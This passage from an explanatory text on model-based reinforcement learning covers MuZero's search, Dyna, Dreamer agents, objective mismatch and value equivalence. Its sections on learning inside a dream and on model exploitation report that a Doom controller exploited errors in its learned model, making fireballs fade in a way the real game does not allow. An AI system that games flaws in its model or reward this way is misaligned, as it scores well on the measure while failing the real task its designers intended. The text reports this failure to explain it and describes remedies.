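MuZero's hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. The dynamics function returns a single next state for each action, so this version of MuZero does not represent chance events.

Each point in the tree is a hidden state, and each branch is an action. For every branch, the search records the number of visits N(a), the average return Q(a) found below it, and the probability P(a) that the prediction function assigned to the action. The search runs many *simulations*, each with three stages.

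**Selection.** Starting from the present state, the search follows the branch with the highest score until it comes to an action it has not yet tried. With N for the total visits to all actions in the current state, the score is:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

The second term is a bonus for actions that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely visited. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows to only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

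In the expansion step, the dynamics function predicts the result of the untried action, and the search adds the new hidden state to the tree. The prediction function then gives that state's action probabilities and value.

**Backup.** The search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new state, as in the short-rollout formula. It then averages the result into Q for every branch on the path and adds one to each branch's visit count.

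Suppose a one-player puzzle pays out only at the end, without discounting, and the search has made 16 visits so far.

| Action | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Action A has the highest average value, but the next simulation tries action B because the search has explored it less. If that simulation ends in a new state with a value of 0.72, B's average rises from 0.52 to (4 × 0.52 + 0.72) / 5 = 0.56, which is higher than A's.

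When the simulations run out, MuZero chooses by visit count rather than average value. If it stopped now, it would pick A with probability 11/17, or 65%, B with 29% and C with 6%. B's lead in average value comes from only five visits, so one odd estimate could have produced it. If B is clearly better, further simulations will keep visiting it and its count will overtake A's. In Atari games, MuZero also became more likely to choose the most-visited action as training went on. In the last quarter of training, it raised the counts to the fourth power before calculating the probabilities, which would give A 96% here.

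After each move in the real game, MuZero observes the result and searches again, which is why Hamrick and colleagues describe its way of acting as a form of model predictive control. It is not given the rules, though it is told which moves are legal in the actual position. Inside the search tree it has no such information, so it could in principle explore illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to give them almost no probability.

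With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, even though AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, was given the rules. With 50 simulations per decision, MuZero also beat R2D2, the best model-free system of the time, in 42 of 57 Atari games. Earlier methods with learned models had performed much worse than model-free ones on Atari. Search at the moment of choice may not account for all of MuZero's performance, since MuZero also uses its searches to train the network.

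### New goals and the price of each decision

Planning at decision time is attractive mainly because a new goal doesn't require new training. LeWM and V-JEPA 2 learned without any task, and a new goal picture changes only the function that the planner minimises. A goal-conditioned policy such as Octo can also take a new goal picture, but a planner can handle other kinds of request. For example, its user could add a penalty for moving the gripper near a glass, as long as the codes record where the glass is.

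MuZero and TD-MPC2 lose some of this flexibility because their value functions go out of date when the reward changes, as the model-free agent's stored values did in the two-room example. The agent then has to plan far enough ahead to do without them, or learn new ones. Hamrick and colleagues note that decision-time planners adapt quickly to new situations but may fall short when rewards are rare or a task needs long-term strategy, which is where a value function helps most.

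The price is computation at every decision.

| Planner | Model predictions per plan | Actions before replanning | Reported time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, Push-T | up to 45,000 | 25 | under 1 second |
| V-JEPA 2, robot arm | 8,000 | 1 | 16 seconds |
| Cosmos, robot arm | 800 | 1 | 4 minutes |
| MuZero, Go | up to 800 | 1 | about 0.1 seconds |

Only the two robot rows come from the same hardware. Cosmos is a video-generation model that the V-JEPA 2 team adapted to accept robot actions as input. It needed about 0.3 seconds per prediction, compared with 2 milliseconds for V-JEPA 2. A pick-and-place attempt takes up to 18 actions, so planning alone can take nearly five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos. In the laboratory where the team tested both, Cosmos never picked up and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the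 box.

Maes and colleagues report that LeWM plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which has to process about 200 times as many codes per image. LeWM still took more than ten seconds per Push-T attempt in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, who call this delay the "planning tax". They also trained a small network to output LeWM's actions without search.

Other designs keep the search but start it from better candidates. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to predict the next latent state and to propose actions. The agent can execute a proposal directly or, when a decision needs more computation, sample several and use the model's predictions to choose among them.

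## How does a model train a policy?

An agent that searches at every decision never gets faster at a familiar task. V-JEPA 2's planner searches from scratch before each movement, even if the arm has just picked up the same cup. Background planning does this work during training, so the agent only runs its policy when it acts.

### Dyna

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes Dyna, Richard Sutton's design from 1990 and 1991, as a single loop of real experience, model learning, planning and acting. On each pass, the agent:

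1. acts, and observes the reward and the next state;
2. updates its value estimates from this real step;
3. updates its model from the same step;
4. picks states it has visited before, uses the model to predict where an action there would lead, and updates its value estimates from the prediction as if the step had been real. It repeats this as often as time allows.

Take the earlier corridor, with γ = 0.9, five cells and 10 points for leaving the last one. To keep the numbers simple, each update replaces the old value completely. On its first trip the agent happens to walk straight through. Only the last cell gains a value, because each time the agent updated one of the others, the next cell was still worth nothing. The agent then stands still and runs simulated updates:

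| Value of stepping forward from | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the real trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After simulating cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| After simulating cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| After simulating cell 2 | 0 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| After simulating cell 1 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Four simulated updates, made in the right order, carry the reward back to the start. Without them, each further trip would move it back by one cell, so the agent would need four more trips, or 20 real steps. If the agent picks among its five recorded steps at random, it needs 20 simulated updates on average, because each of the four useful ones takes an average of five draws.

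In this corridor, the agent could have replayed its recorded steps instead of using a model. A model becomes useful when it can predict steps that the agent has not recorded, such as what would follow a different action chosen by a policy that has changed since the recording.

### Learning inside a dream

A table can hold a corridor but not a video game. In *World Models*, their paper from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber built an agent from three neural networks, which they trained separately, as *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) notes:

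- the vision part, V, compresses each frame into a short code from which it can approximately reconstruct the frame;
- the memory part, M, is a recurrent network that predicts the next code from the codes and actions so far. It outputs a mixture of several normal distributions, so it can represent a monster that may or may not fire;
- the controller, C, is a tiny policy that chooses the action.

C is small enough to train with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples and selects controllers much as the cross-entropy method does with plans.

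Ha and Schmidhuber trained C to play a car-racing game in the real game. For a level of the shooting game *Doom* in which the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible, they gave M the same programming interface as a game and trained C entirely inside it. C found a way to move so that the predicted monsters never fired, or fireballs faded as they formed, which isn't possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

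To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness by raising the *temperature*, a setting that gives unlikely outcomes more weight when M samples the next code. If M assigns a fireball a probability of 10%, a temperature of 2 raises it to 25%. This makes M's predictions less accurate, but C can no longer rely on a flaw that appears only some of the time. According to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the resulting agent survived for an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, much longer than it did inside the noisier M. The game counts as solved at 750.

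### Short rollouts from real states

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller played whole games inside M, so errors had time to accumulate. Michael Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimisation) in 2019. To limit this accumulation, it uses what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls short rollouts, which start from states the agent has actually visited. The agent draws a state from its records, follows its current policy in the model for k steps, and trains the policy on the result. Some of the recorded states come near the end of a long task, so the agent can learn about the end without predicting everything before it.

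Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on how well the policy will do in the real environment. Two of its terms combine, which gives:

true return ≥ return in the branched rollouts − 2 r_max [ γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

- r_max is the largest reward a single step can give.
- ε_π is the difference between the present policy and the one that collected the data, in the state where they differ most.
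- ε_m is the model's error, the difference between the predicted and the true probabilities of the next state and reward, in the states the present policy visits.
- k is the number of simulated steps.

Both differences lie between 0 and 1. The first term in the brackets is there because the rollouts start in states that an older policy reached. It shrinks as k grows, because a longer rollout spends more time following the current policy. The second term grows with k as the model's errors add up.

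With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε_π = 0.05, the bound deducts these amounts from the return in the model:

| Simulated steps | Deduction if ε_m = 0.01 | Deduction if ε_m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| 16 | 5.1 | 17.9 |
| 40 | 8.1 | 40.1 |

The return can't exceed 10 here, so a deduction of 10 guarantees nothing, and even the best entry deducts half of the maximum return. The bound is too loose to choose k in practice, but it does show when a model helps at all: the first simulated step lowers the deduction only if the model's error, ε_m, is smaller than the change in the policy, ε_π.

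However, ε_m is unknown until the new policy has acted. Janner and colleagues also derived a more cautious bound that uses only the model's error on the old data, but this bound is always tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model. Their case for short rollouts therefore depends on experiments in which models stayed fairly accurate as the policy moved away from the old data.

### The Dreamer agents

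Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed the idea furthest, in a series of agents called Dreamer that began in 2019. Dreamer trains the vision and memory parts together. The first three versions use a *recurrent state-space model*, which PlaNet, the planner from 2018, had used before them. Its latent state has two parts, a memory h and a code z for what is new in the current observation x:

memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

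code, given the observation: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

code, predicted without it: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". While the agent acts, it computes the code from what it observes. In a rollout there is nothing to observe, so the model uses the predicted code. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

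The version in Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, known as DreamerV3, trains this model with three losses:

- The *prediction loss* penalises errors in the reconstruction, the reward and the continuation.
- The *dynamics loss* moves the predicted distribution p towards the distribution q that the model computes from the observation.
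- The *representation loss* moves q towards p, so that the codes become easier to predict. Its weight is only a tenth of the others'.

The weights differ because the encoder could make its code easy to predict by leaving out everything surprising. If training moved q toward p as strongly as it moves p toward q, the encoder could omit a fireball, and the model would not have to learn when fireballs appear. As a second safeguard, the last two losses have no effect below 1.44 bits, so training then concentrates on the prediction loss.

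The policy, or *actor*, learns entirely from rollouts of 16 steps that start from recorded states. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value of each predicted state, so that rewards after the sixteenth step also count. For each state in the rollout, working backwards from the last, the agent computes a *bootstrapped return*:

return = reward + γ × [ (1 − λ) × critic's value of the next state + λ × return from the next state ]

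At the last state, the return is the critic's value. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on the rollout instead of the critic. In the corridor, suppose a rollout goes from cell 3 to cell 4 and ends in cell 5, and the critic has learned that cell 5 is worth 10 but still values cell 4 at 0. The return from cell 4 is 0.9 × 10 = 9. For cell 3, λ = 0 gives 0, because it uses only the critic's value for cell 4. λ = 1 gives 8.1, the correct value, and λ = 0.5 gives half of that. A single rollout can therefore carry a reward back over several cells, whereas Dyna's updates moved it one cell at a time.

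The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor makes an action more likely if the return was higher than the critic predicted and less likely if it was lower. The actor also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The critic also trains on real trajectories, at a lower weight, which helps where rewards are hard to predict.

### DreamerV3

The first Dreamer handled only continuous control. The second replaced the normal distributions in its latent state with categorical ones, as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, and surpassed human performance on Atari games. DreamerV3 was designed to learn very different tasks without new settings for each. Much of its design makes learning less sensitive to the size of the numbers involved. For example, the network compresses large values with the function sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into 6.9 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged.

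Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 matched or beat the best specialised methods on most of eight benchmarks, which together contain more than 150 tasks. On Atari it outscored MuZero with a fraction of the computation. On 30 three-dimensional tasks, it did better after 100 million steps than two model-free agents did after a billion, though their designers weren't aiming for data efficiency. When agents had only two hours of play per Atari game, EfficientZero, which searches a tree at each decision, had the best published result. Hafner and colleagues point out that EfficientZero also restarts levels early, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

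Training a policy with a model reduces the experience needed but doesn't save computing. DreamerV3 ran about ten times slower than PPO, a standard model-free method, when it trained on 32 recorded steps for every new one. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction error from shaping DreamerV3's codes, performance fell much more than when they stopped the reward and value errors from doing so. This is some evidence against LeCun's view that reconstruction is a distraction, at least for this kind of model.

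The best-known result comes from the game *Minecraft*, where a player has to gather wood, craft a series of tools and dig deep to find a diamond. DreamerV3 learned from scratch, without human examples, and earned rewards only for milestones along the way. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) observes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally, and suggests that its recurrent memory may not retain information for long enough. The task was also easier than the ordinary game, since blocks broke faster and single actions replaced the crafting menus.

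### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3 had to play for those 1,400 hours. A robot can't practise so freely, because a half-trained policy may damage something. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) asked whether an agent could learn to find diamonds from recordings alone. Their agent, Dreamer 4, did not play the real game until they tested it.

Its world model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has 2 billion parameters including the part that encodes the frames. It generates each new frame's code from noise in four passes. Training has three phases, and each draws on something different in the 2,541 hours of recorded human play:

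| What Dreamer 4 learns | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| World model | Video with the recorded mouse and keyboard actions |
| First policy | Actions from recordings in which the player completed one of 20 tasks |
| Reward for each task | Labels of game events, such as crafting a tool |
| Improved policy | Rollouts inside the model, with no further recordings or play |

In the second phase, the policy copies human players. In the third, it tries actions in the model and learns from the predicted rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the copied policy. The world model stays fixed.

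Two precautions keep the model from predicting success too readily. This is a version of the problem with the braking data. Recordings of players who mined a diamond all end with a diamond, so a model given the task could learn to predict one whatever the agent did. The designers therefore gave the current task to the policy but not to the part that predicts the future. They also trained frame prediction on an even sample of the recordings, without favouring successful ones.

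Each figure below is the share of 1,000 one-hour games in which the agent obtained the item. Gemma 3 is a pretrained vision-language model from Google.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies players, trained from scratch | 54% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Copies players, starting from Gemma 3 | 77% | 11% | 0% |
| Copies players, starting from the world model | 89% | 17% | 0% |
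| Dreamer 4, with added training in the model | 90% | 29% | 0.7% |

The first three rows involve no rollouts, so the gain from 54% to 89% for the stone pickaxe comes from better codes. Training inside the model adds almost nothing there but makes a clear difference for the iron pickaxe, which takes many more steps. It also shortens the time successful games took to reach the iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to 13. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only seven games, though no other agent in the comparison found any. It also had help with the long-range plan, because during the test it received a fixed list of subtasks, from mining ten logs to crafting an iron pickaxe, much as V-JEPA 2 received its intermediate pictures.

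A human player tested Dreamer 4's model by trying 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model of *Minecraft*. However, Dreamer 4's model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*, the change from earlier Dreamers is that the model is slower but accurate enough to train a policy without mixing in real experience.

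In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested how many of the recordings need action labels. They trained the model on all of the video but removed most of the recorded actions, then scored how closely its predictions matched real frames, on a scale from 0% for a model trained without actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on one measure of similarity and 100% on another. With ten hours, it reached 53% and 75%. It also did well (76% and 80%) in two underground or alien regions of the game for which it had seen video but no actions. This matters because the internet has a great deal of video without action labels. But the experiment measured only video prediction, and no agent trained in these models, so it remains open whether a policy would learn as much in one of them.

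Zhu reports that by 2026, researchers had begun using learned models in the same way to improve robot policies that start from pretrained vision-language models.

### Sampling outcomes or following slopes

DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 use the model as a simulator. The actor tries an action in it, and training makes that action more or less likely depending on the outcome. The gradients used in gradient-based planning can also train a policy. If the model and the policy are both differentiable, the agent can backpropagate through every predicted step to find how the return would change with each policy parameter. The first Dreamer learned this way.

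Gradients save the most rollouts when there are many choices to adjust. A robot with 20 joints makes 320 choices over 16 steps, and a sampled rollout gives one total reward for all of them, so it takes many rollouts to work out which choices mattered. With gradients, a single rollout shows how a small change to each choice would affect the total.

The slopes have their own weaknesses. To pass back through 16 steps, the agent multiplies 16 slopes. The product is about 657 if each step enlarges a small change by half and about 0.000015 if each step halves it, and neither is much use for training. The model's slopes can also be wrong where its predictions are nearly right. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and the true reward is −(θ − 3)², which has a slope of about 6 near θ = 0. The model adds a ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000θ), to this reward. No prediction is off by more than 0.01, which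 would have little effect on an agent that samples. But the slope can be off by 10, which is more than the true slope of 6, so it may have the wrong sign.

Slopes are also undefined for a choice between separate options, such as which key to press, unless the designer substitutes an approximation. Sampling has none of these problems, and it works with any model, including one that isn't a neural network. Its main drawback is the number of rollouts it needs, but rollouts in a model take fairly little compute. DreamerV3 uses sampling for both discrete and continuous actions.

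### Cheap actions, fixed goals

DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead when it plays, so choosing each action takes little compute, but its policy can pursue only the goals it was trained on. Dreamer 4's policy accepts 20 tasks, and building a wall isn't one of them. The human player built a wall inside Dreamer 4's world model, which shows that the model can predict how a wall goes up, but the policy can't use this ability. It would need a reward for walls and another round of training in the model, whereas a planner would need only a way to score the result.

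The model's errors pass into the policy too. DreamerV3 can correct some of them because it keeps playing while it learns. If its policy relies on a flaw in the model, it eventually tries the same actions in the real game and doesn't get the predicted reward, and the model then trains on that result. Dreamer 4 has no such check, which is one reason to keep its policy close to what human players did. Correcting the model doesn't change the policy until the policy is trained again, whereas a planner would use the corrected model at its next decision.

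## What must a learned model get right?

A learned model doesn't have to be right about everything, because most of what it could predict doesn't affect which action is best. Conversely, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator for control if it loses track of hidden states or the effects of actions. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do with a model, since the harm from an error depends on where it occurs and how the agent uses the predictions.

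### Errors that accumulate

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability 0.02, independently of the other steps, and a rollout never recovers from an error. An n-step rollout then has a 0.98ⁿ chance of containing no error, so about 10% of 5-step rollouts contain an error, as do 28% of 16-step rollouts (the length DreamerV3 uses) and 64% of 50-step rollouts. Researchers call this buildup of error over a rollout *compounding error*.

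Real errors can be milder or worse than this. A model with a slightly wrong starting point for a marble in a bowl will still predict correctly that it comes to rest at the bottom, but for a pencil standing on its tip, the smallest error can reverse the direction of the predicted fall. Errors are also rarely independent. After the first one, the model predicts from its own incorrect state, which may be unlike anything in its training data, so another error becomes more likely. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that long rollouts easily drift into states that no reasonable trajectory contains.

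He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how prediction error grows with the horizon in MuZero agents. They tested agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. For actions drawn from MuZero's own policy, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the agent would actually have collected. The error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest they tested, ten steps (five in Breakout), which was also the length of the rollouts the model had trained on.

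### Searching for the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted score, so it favors plans that the model overrates as well as plans that are good. *Model exploitation* occurs when a planner or policy scores well in the model by relying on the model's errors. For example, a controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's model of *Doom* learned to exploit such errors to make fireballs fade.

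Suppose no plan is worth more than 8 points. The model predicts the value of 99% of plans exactly, but it predicts 10 points for the other 1%, whatever they are worth. If the planner compares 10 randomly drawn plans, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is overrated, and the planner will then choose an overrated plan. With 100 plans the chance is 63%, and with 300, the number LeWM's published planner draws per round, it is 95%. Methods such as the cross-entropy method find these mistakes faster, since each round samples more plans near the ones that scored best. Underrated plans do less harm, because the planner passes over them and loses only the difference in value between the plan it missed and the one it chose.

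In Chen's Push-T experiment, a longer search found a plan that scored better but failed, which may be a small example of this. The full experiment compared three search lengths at one decision in each of 16 cases, testing eight scenes with two related world models.

| Updates at one decision | Successes out of 16 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 7 |

Every change occurred in a single scene. With LeWM, the planner succeeded with 4 updates but failed with 8. With the other model, it succeeded with 8 but failed with 12, while the predicted cost fell from 21.7 to 7.5. The two results share an encoder and a scene, so they are closer to one observation than to two. The cause may not be model exploitation, because a poor distance measure can give a worse plan a lower cost even when every prediction is right.

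### Likelihood and reward

Most designers train a model to give recorded transitions a high probability and then hand it to a planner that tries to collect reward. Lambert and colleagues call the gap between these two aims *objective mismatch*:

training: choose the model's parameters θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a), summing over recorded steps

control: choose actions to maximise the predicted Σ r(s, a), summing over the planner's horizon

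The model's training objective does not include the reward, so a recorded step on the way to the goal counts as much as one in a region the agent will never visit again.

To see how much this matters, Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart and pole and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each model predicted a probability distribution for the next state from a state and an action. A planner then used the cross-entropy method to choose actions with each model, and the team averaged its reward over ten trials. They compared this reward with the likelihood the model gave to three kinds of data: expert runs, runs by a learning agent, and samples from all over the state space.

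Models with a higher likelihood on expert data tended to yield more reward, but with a lot of scatter. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data from the whole space. This is partly unsurprising, since accuracy in states the agent never visits should not affect its reward. But designers often can't tell in advance which states those are, so they have to judge the model on the data they have.

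The mismatch also appeared during training. When cart-pole models learned from data covering the whole state space, reward peaked and then declined, while likelihood on held-out data was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the training set. Choosing the model with the best likelihood would therefore have given a worse controller than choosing the one at peak reward.

In another test, the team started with a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, where the maximum is about 180. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. So two models can have almost the same likelihood but earn very different rewards. But ordinary training doesn't search for such models, and the test doesn't show how often it produces one by chance.

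Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to training steps close to an expert's trajectory. This improved control when data were scarce, but it requires a good trajectory before the agent has learned to produce one. The data must also include states farther from that trajectory, because the controller strays from it and then needs to know how to get back. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the proposed solutions. It reports that predictive accuracy is often not correlated with the quality of the actions, and that how best to learn the model remains unresolved.

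### When a wrong model is good enough

If a planner uses a model only to calculate values, the model can be wrong in any way that leaves those values unchanged. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. For a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number, the Bellman update is:

T_π v(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

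The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. A model has its own versions of R and P, so it has its own update. Two models are *value equivalent* with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if their updates agree in every state for every policy and every function in those sets.

In a three-room version of the two-room world, rooms X and Y hold 10 points each, Z holds none, and there is no discounting.

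| Action | Source | To X | To Y | To Z | Value, points in X and Y | Value, points in X only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Environment | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 8 |
| A | Model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| B | Environment | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | Model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The model swaps X and Y for action A. This makes no difference for an agent that always takes A, because the value is 9 in both the model and the environment. The model and the environment are equivalent for that one policy and that one set of room values.

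Suppose the agent now considers taking B. The model gives B a value of 10 although it is worth 5, so a planner would switch from A to B and lose 4 points on average. The original requirement allowed this error because the only policy in the set never took B. Equivalence can also fail if the agent keeps taking A but someone removes the points from Y. A is then worth 8, but the model gives it a value of 1.

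Adding policies or functions to the sets rules out more models. With all policies and all functions, only a perfect model is left, or none if the designer's class of models doesn't include a perfect one. In a finite environment, a finite number of requirements is enough, because a model that gives the right updates for two functions also gives them for any weighted sum of the two. Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, has 250 states and three actions, so the full transition table has 187,500 entries. Requiring the right update for one function, in every state and under every action, imposes 750 equations on the table. It takes 250 independent functions to determine the whole table, but an agent with one task may need far fewer. Similarly, in Richens and colleagues' result about recovering a model from an agent's choices, it takes a rich set of goals to determine the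 probabilities.

Grimm and colleagues also show why a designer might prefer such a model to the most likely one. In their example, the agent earns a point whenever it arrives in state 1. It always returns to state 1 from states 2 and 3. In state 1, it chooses between two actions, here called left and right. The model is too simple to be exact because it has to give states 1 and 3 the same probability.

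| Action in state 1 | Source | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Left | Fitted by likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Left | Fitted by value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right | All three | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Left is the better action because it is more likely to keep the agent in state 1. The model fitted by likelihood gives left only a 0.3 probability of doing so, less than the 0.4 for right, so the planner chooses right and earns about 62 points per 100 steps instead of 71. The model fitted by value can't reach the true probability of 0.6 either, but it gives left 0.5, which is enough for the planner to choose left. The value-fitted model has the worst possible likelihood because it gives zero probability to a move that happens 40% of the time.

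In experiments on Catch, a four-room maze and a cart-pole task, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained for likelihood. The advantage was especially large for the models with the most restricted capacity. With unlimited capacity and data, the two objectives would not conflict, because a perfect model is value equivalent for every policy and function.

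A model learned for one narrow purpose may be of little use for another. Similarly, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that fitting a model only to data from the current policy is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a critical problem when the environment changes.

### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

MuZero is the best-known system that roughly follows this principle. Its dynamics function learns only from errors in predicted rewards, values and action probabilities, not observations. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up by Grimm's group, connects MuZero's training to a looser requirement. The model must give every policy in a set its true long-run value, but its individual updates may differ from the environment's. Making a simplified version of MuZero's loss small limits how far the model can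 violate this requirement.

He et al. checked whether trained MuZero models have the property. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. At each sampled state, they ran every possible sequence of actions (eight steps in Cart Pole, four in the others) through the model and compared the predicted reward with the true one. The error was larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later, better policies. This was less evident in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

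This is a problem for planning, which improves on a policy by finding actions the policy would not have taken. To measure the effect, He and colleagues ran MuZero's tree search with its learned model and with the true environment. They also ran it with and without the *policy prior*, the network's action probabilities, which steer the search. Without the prior, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, search with the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true environment could. In Breakout, it did not beat the prior.

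The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, the team found smaller model errors along the paths the search explored with the prior than along those it explored without it. They speculate that the model may mainly provide a richer way to represent values and policies, with only limited scope for finding better ones.

The experiment probably understates how much MuZero normally gains from search, because the team isolated the model by replacing the learned values at the ends of the search paths with random rollouts. Unmodified MuZero did substantially better with search than without it throughout training, though the learned values may account for part of the difference. The results also come from three environments without chance events.

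He et al. suggest that training the model to reconstruct observations might help it generalise when data are limited, because observations contain more information than rewards. DreamerV3's dependence on reconstruction fits this idea. However, when Hamrick et al. added a reconstruction loss to MuZero, the model became only slightly more accurate and MuZero behaved much as before.

### Remedies and their costs

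The simplest remedy is a short horizon, as in MBPO's rollouts, but the agent then depends on a value function for everything beyond that horizon, and the value function has its own errors. The best horizon also varies between systems. Hamrick and colleagues point out that long rollouts hurt performance in some studies, while in others performance keeps improving with deeper search.

Replanning clears accumulated errors but does not correct the model. If a robot's model predicts that a locked door will open, the robot pushes the door, observes that it is still shut, and makes a new plan based on the same wrong prediction. Replanning also multiplies the computation. V-JEPA 2, for example, takes 16 seconds per movement.

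An agent can detect unreliable predictions with an *ensemble*, a set of models trained on the same task with different starting weights and often different samples of the data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one, and they can all make the same mistake. If five models learned from the recorded drives in which braking seemed to cause collisions, all five would predict an 18% risk after braking. Ensembles also don't remove objective mismatch. In Lambert and colleagues' cart-pole test, ensembles reached a higher reward than models that gave a single prediction without probabilities, but their reward also declined while their likelihood was still improving.

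A planner can turn this disagreement into a penalty. This is most useful when the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't check its plans in the real environment. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts an uncertainty term from each predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the following example, five models predict the reward for two plans, and each plan's uncertainty is the standard deviation of its five predictions.

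| Plan | Predictions | Mean | Uncertainty | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 6, 7, 10, 13, 14 | 10 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

Without a penalty the agent chooses the unfamiliar plan, and with λ = 1 it chooses the familiar one. MOReL, also from 2020, uses a threshold instead. If the models' predictions for a step differ too much, the rollout ends there with a large negative reward, so the agent learns to avoid such steps even when the average prediction is favorable.

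Both methods make the agent pessimistic, so it may reject a plan that is actually better. If the recordings come from mediocre drivers, a strong penalty keeps the agent close to mediocre driving. A weak penalty lets the agent exploit the model's errors, and the right strength is hard to find without trying the policy in the real environment, which the designer wanted to avoid.

An agent that can still collect data has a reason to do the opposite and try the unfamiliar plan, because the result would show which of the five models was closest and give all five new data to learn from. He and colleagues describe exploration methods that reward an agent for going where its model is uncertain or wrong.

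## How much of the benefit comes from planning itself?

If MuZero beats a model-free agent, the advantage may come from something other than the search it runs when choosing an action. MuZero also trains on the results of its searches, and it searches while gathering experience, which affects the situations it learns from. Learning to predict several steps ahead may also give its network better internal representations, which would help even an agent that never searched. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by removing or replacing one part of a system at a time.

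### Taking MuZero apart

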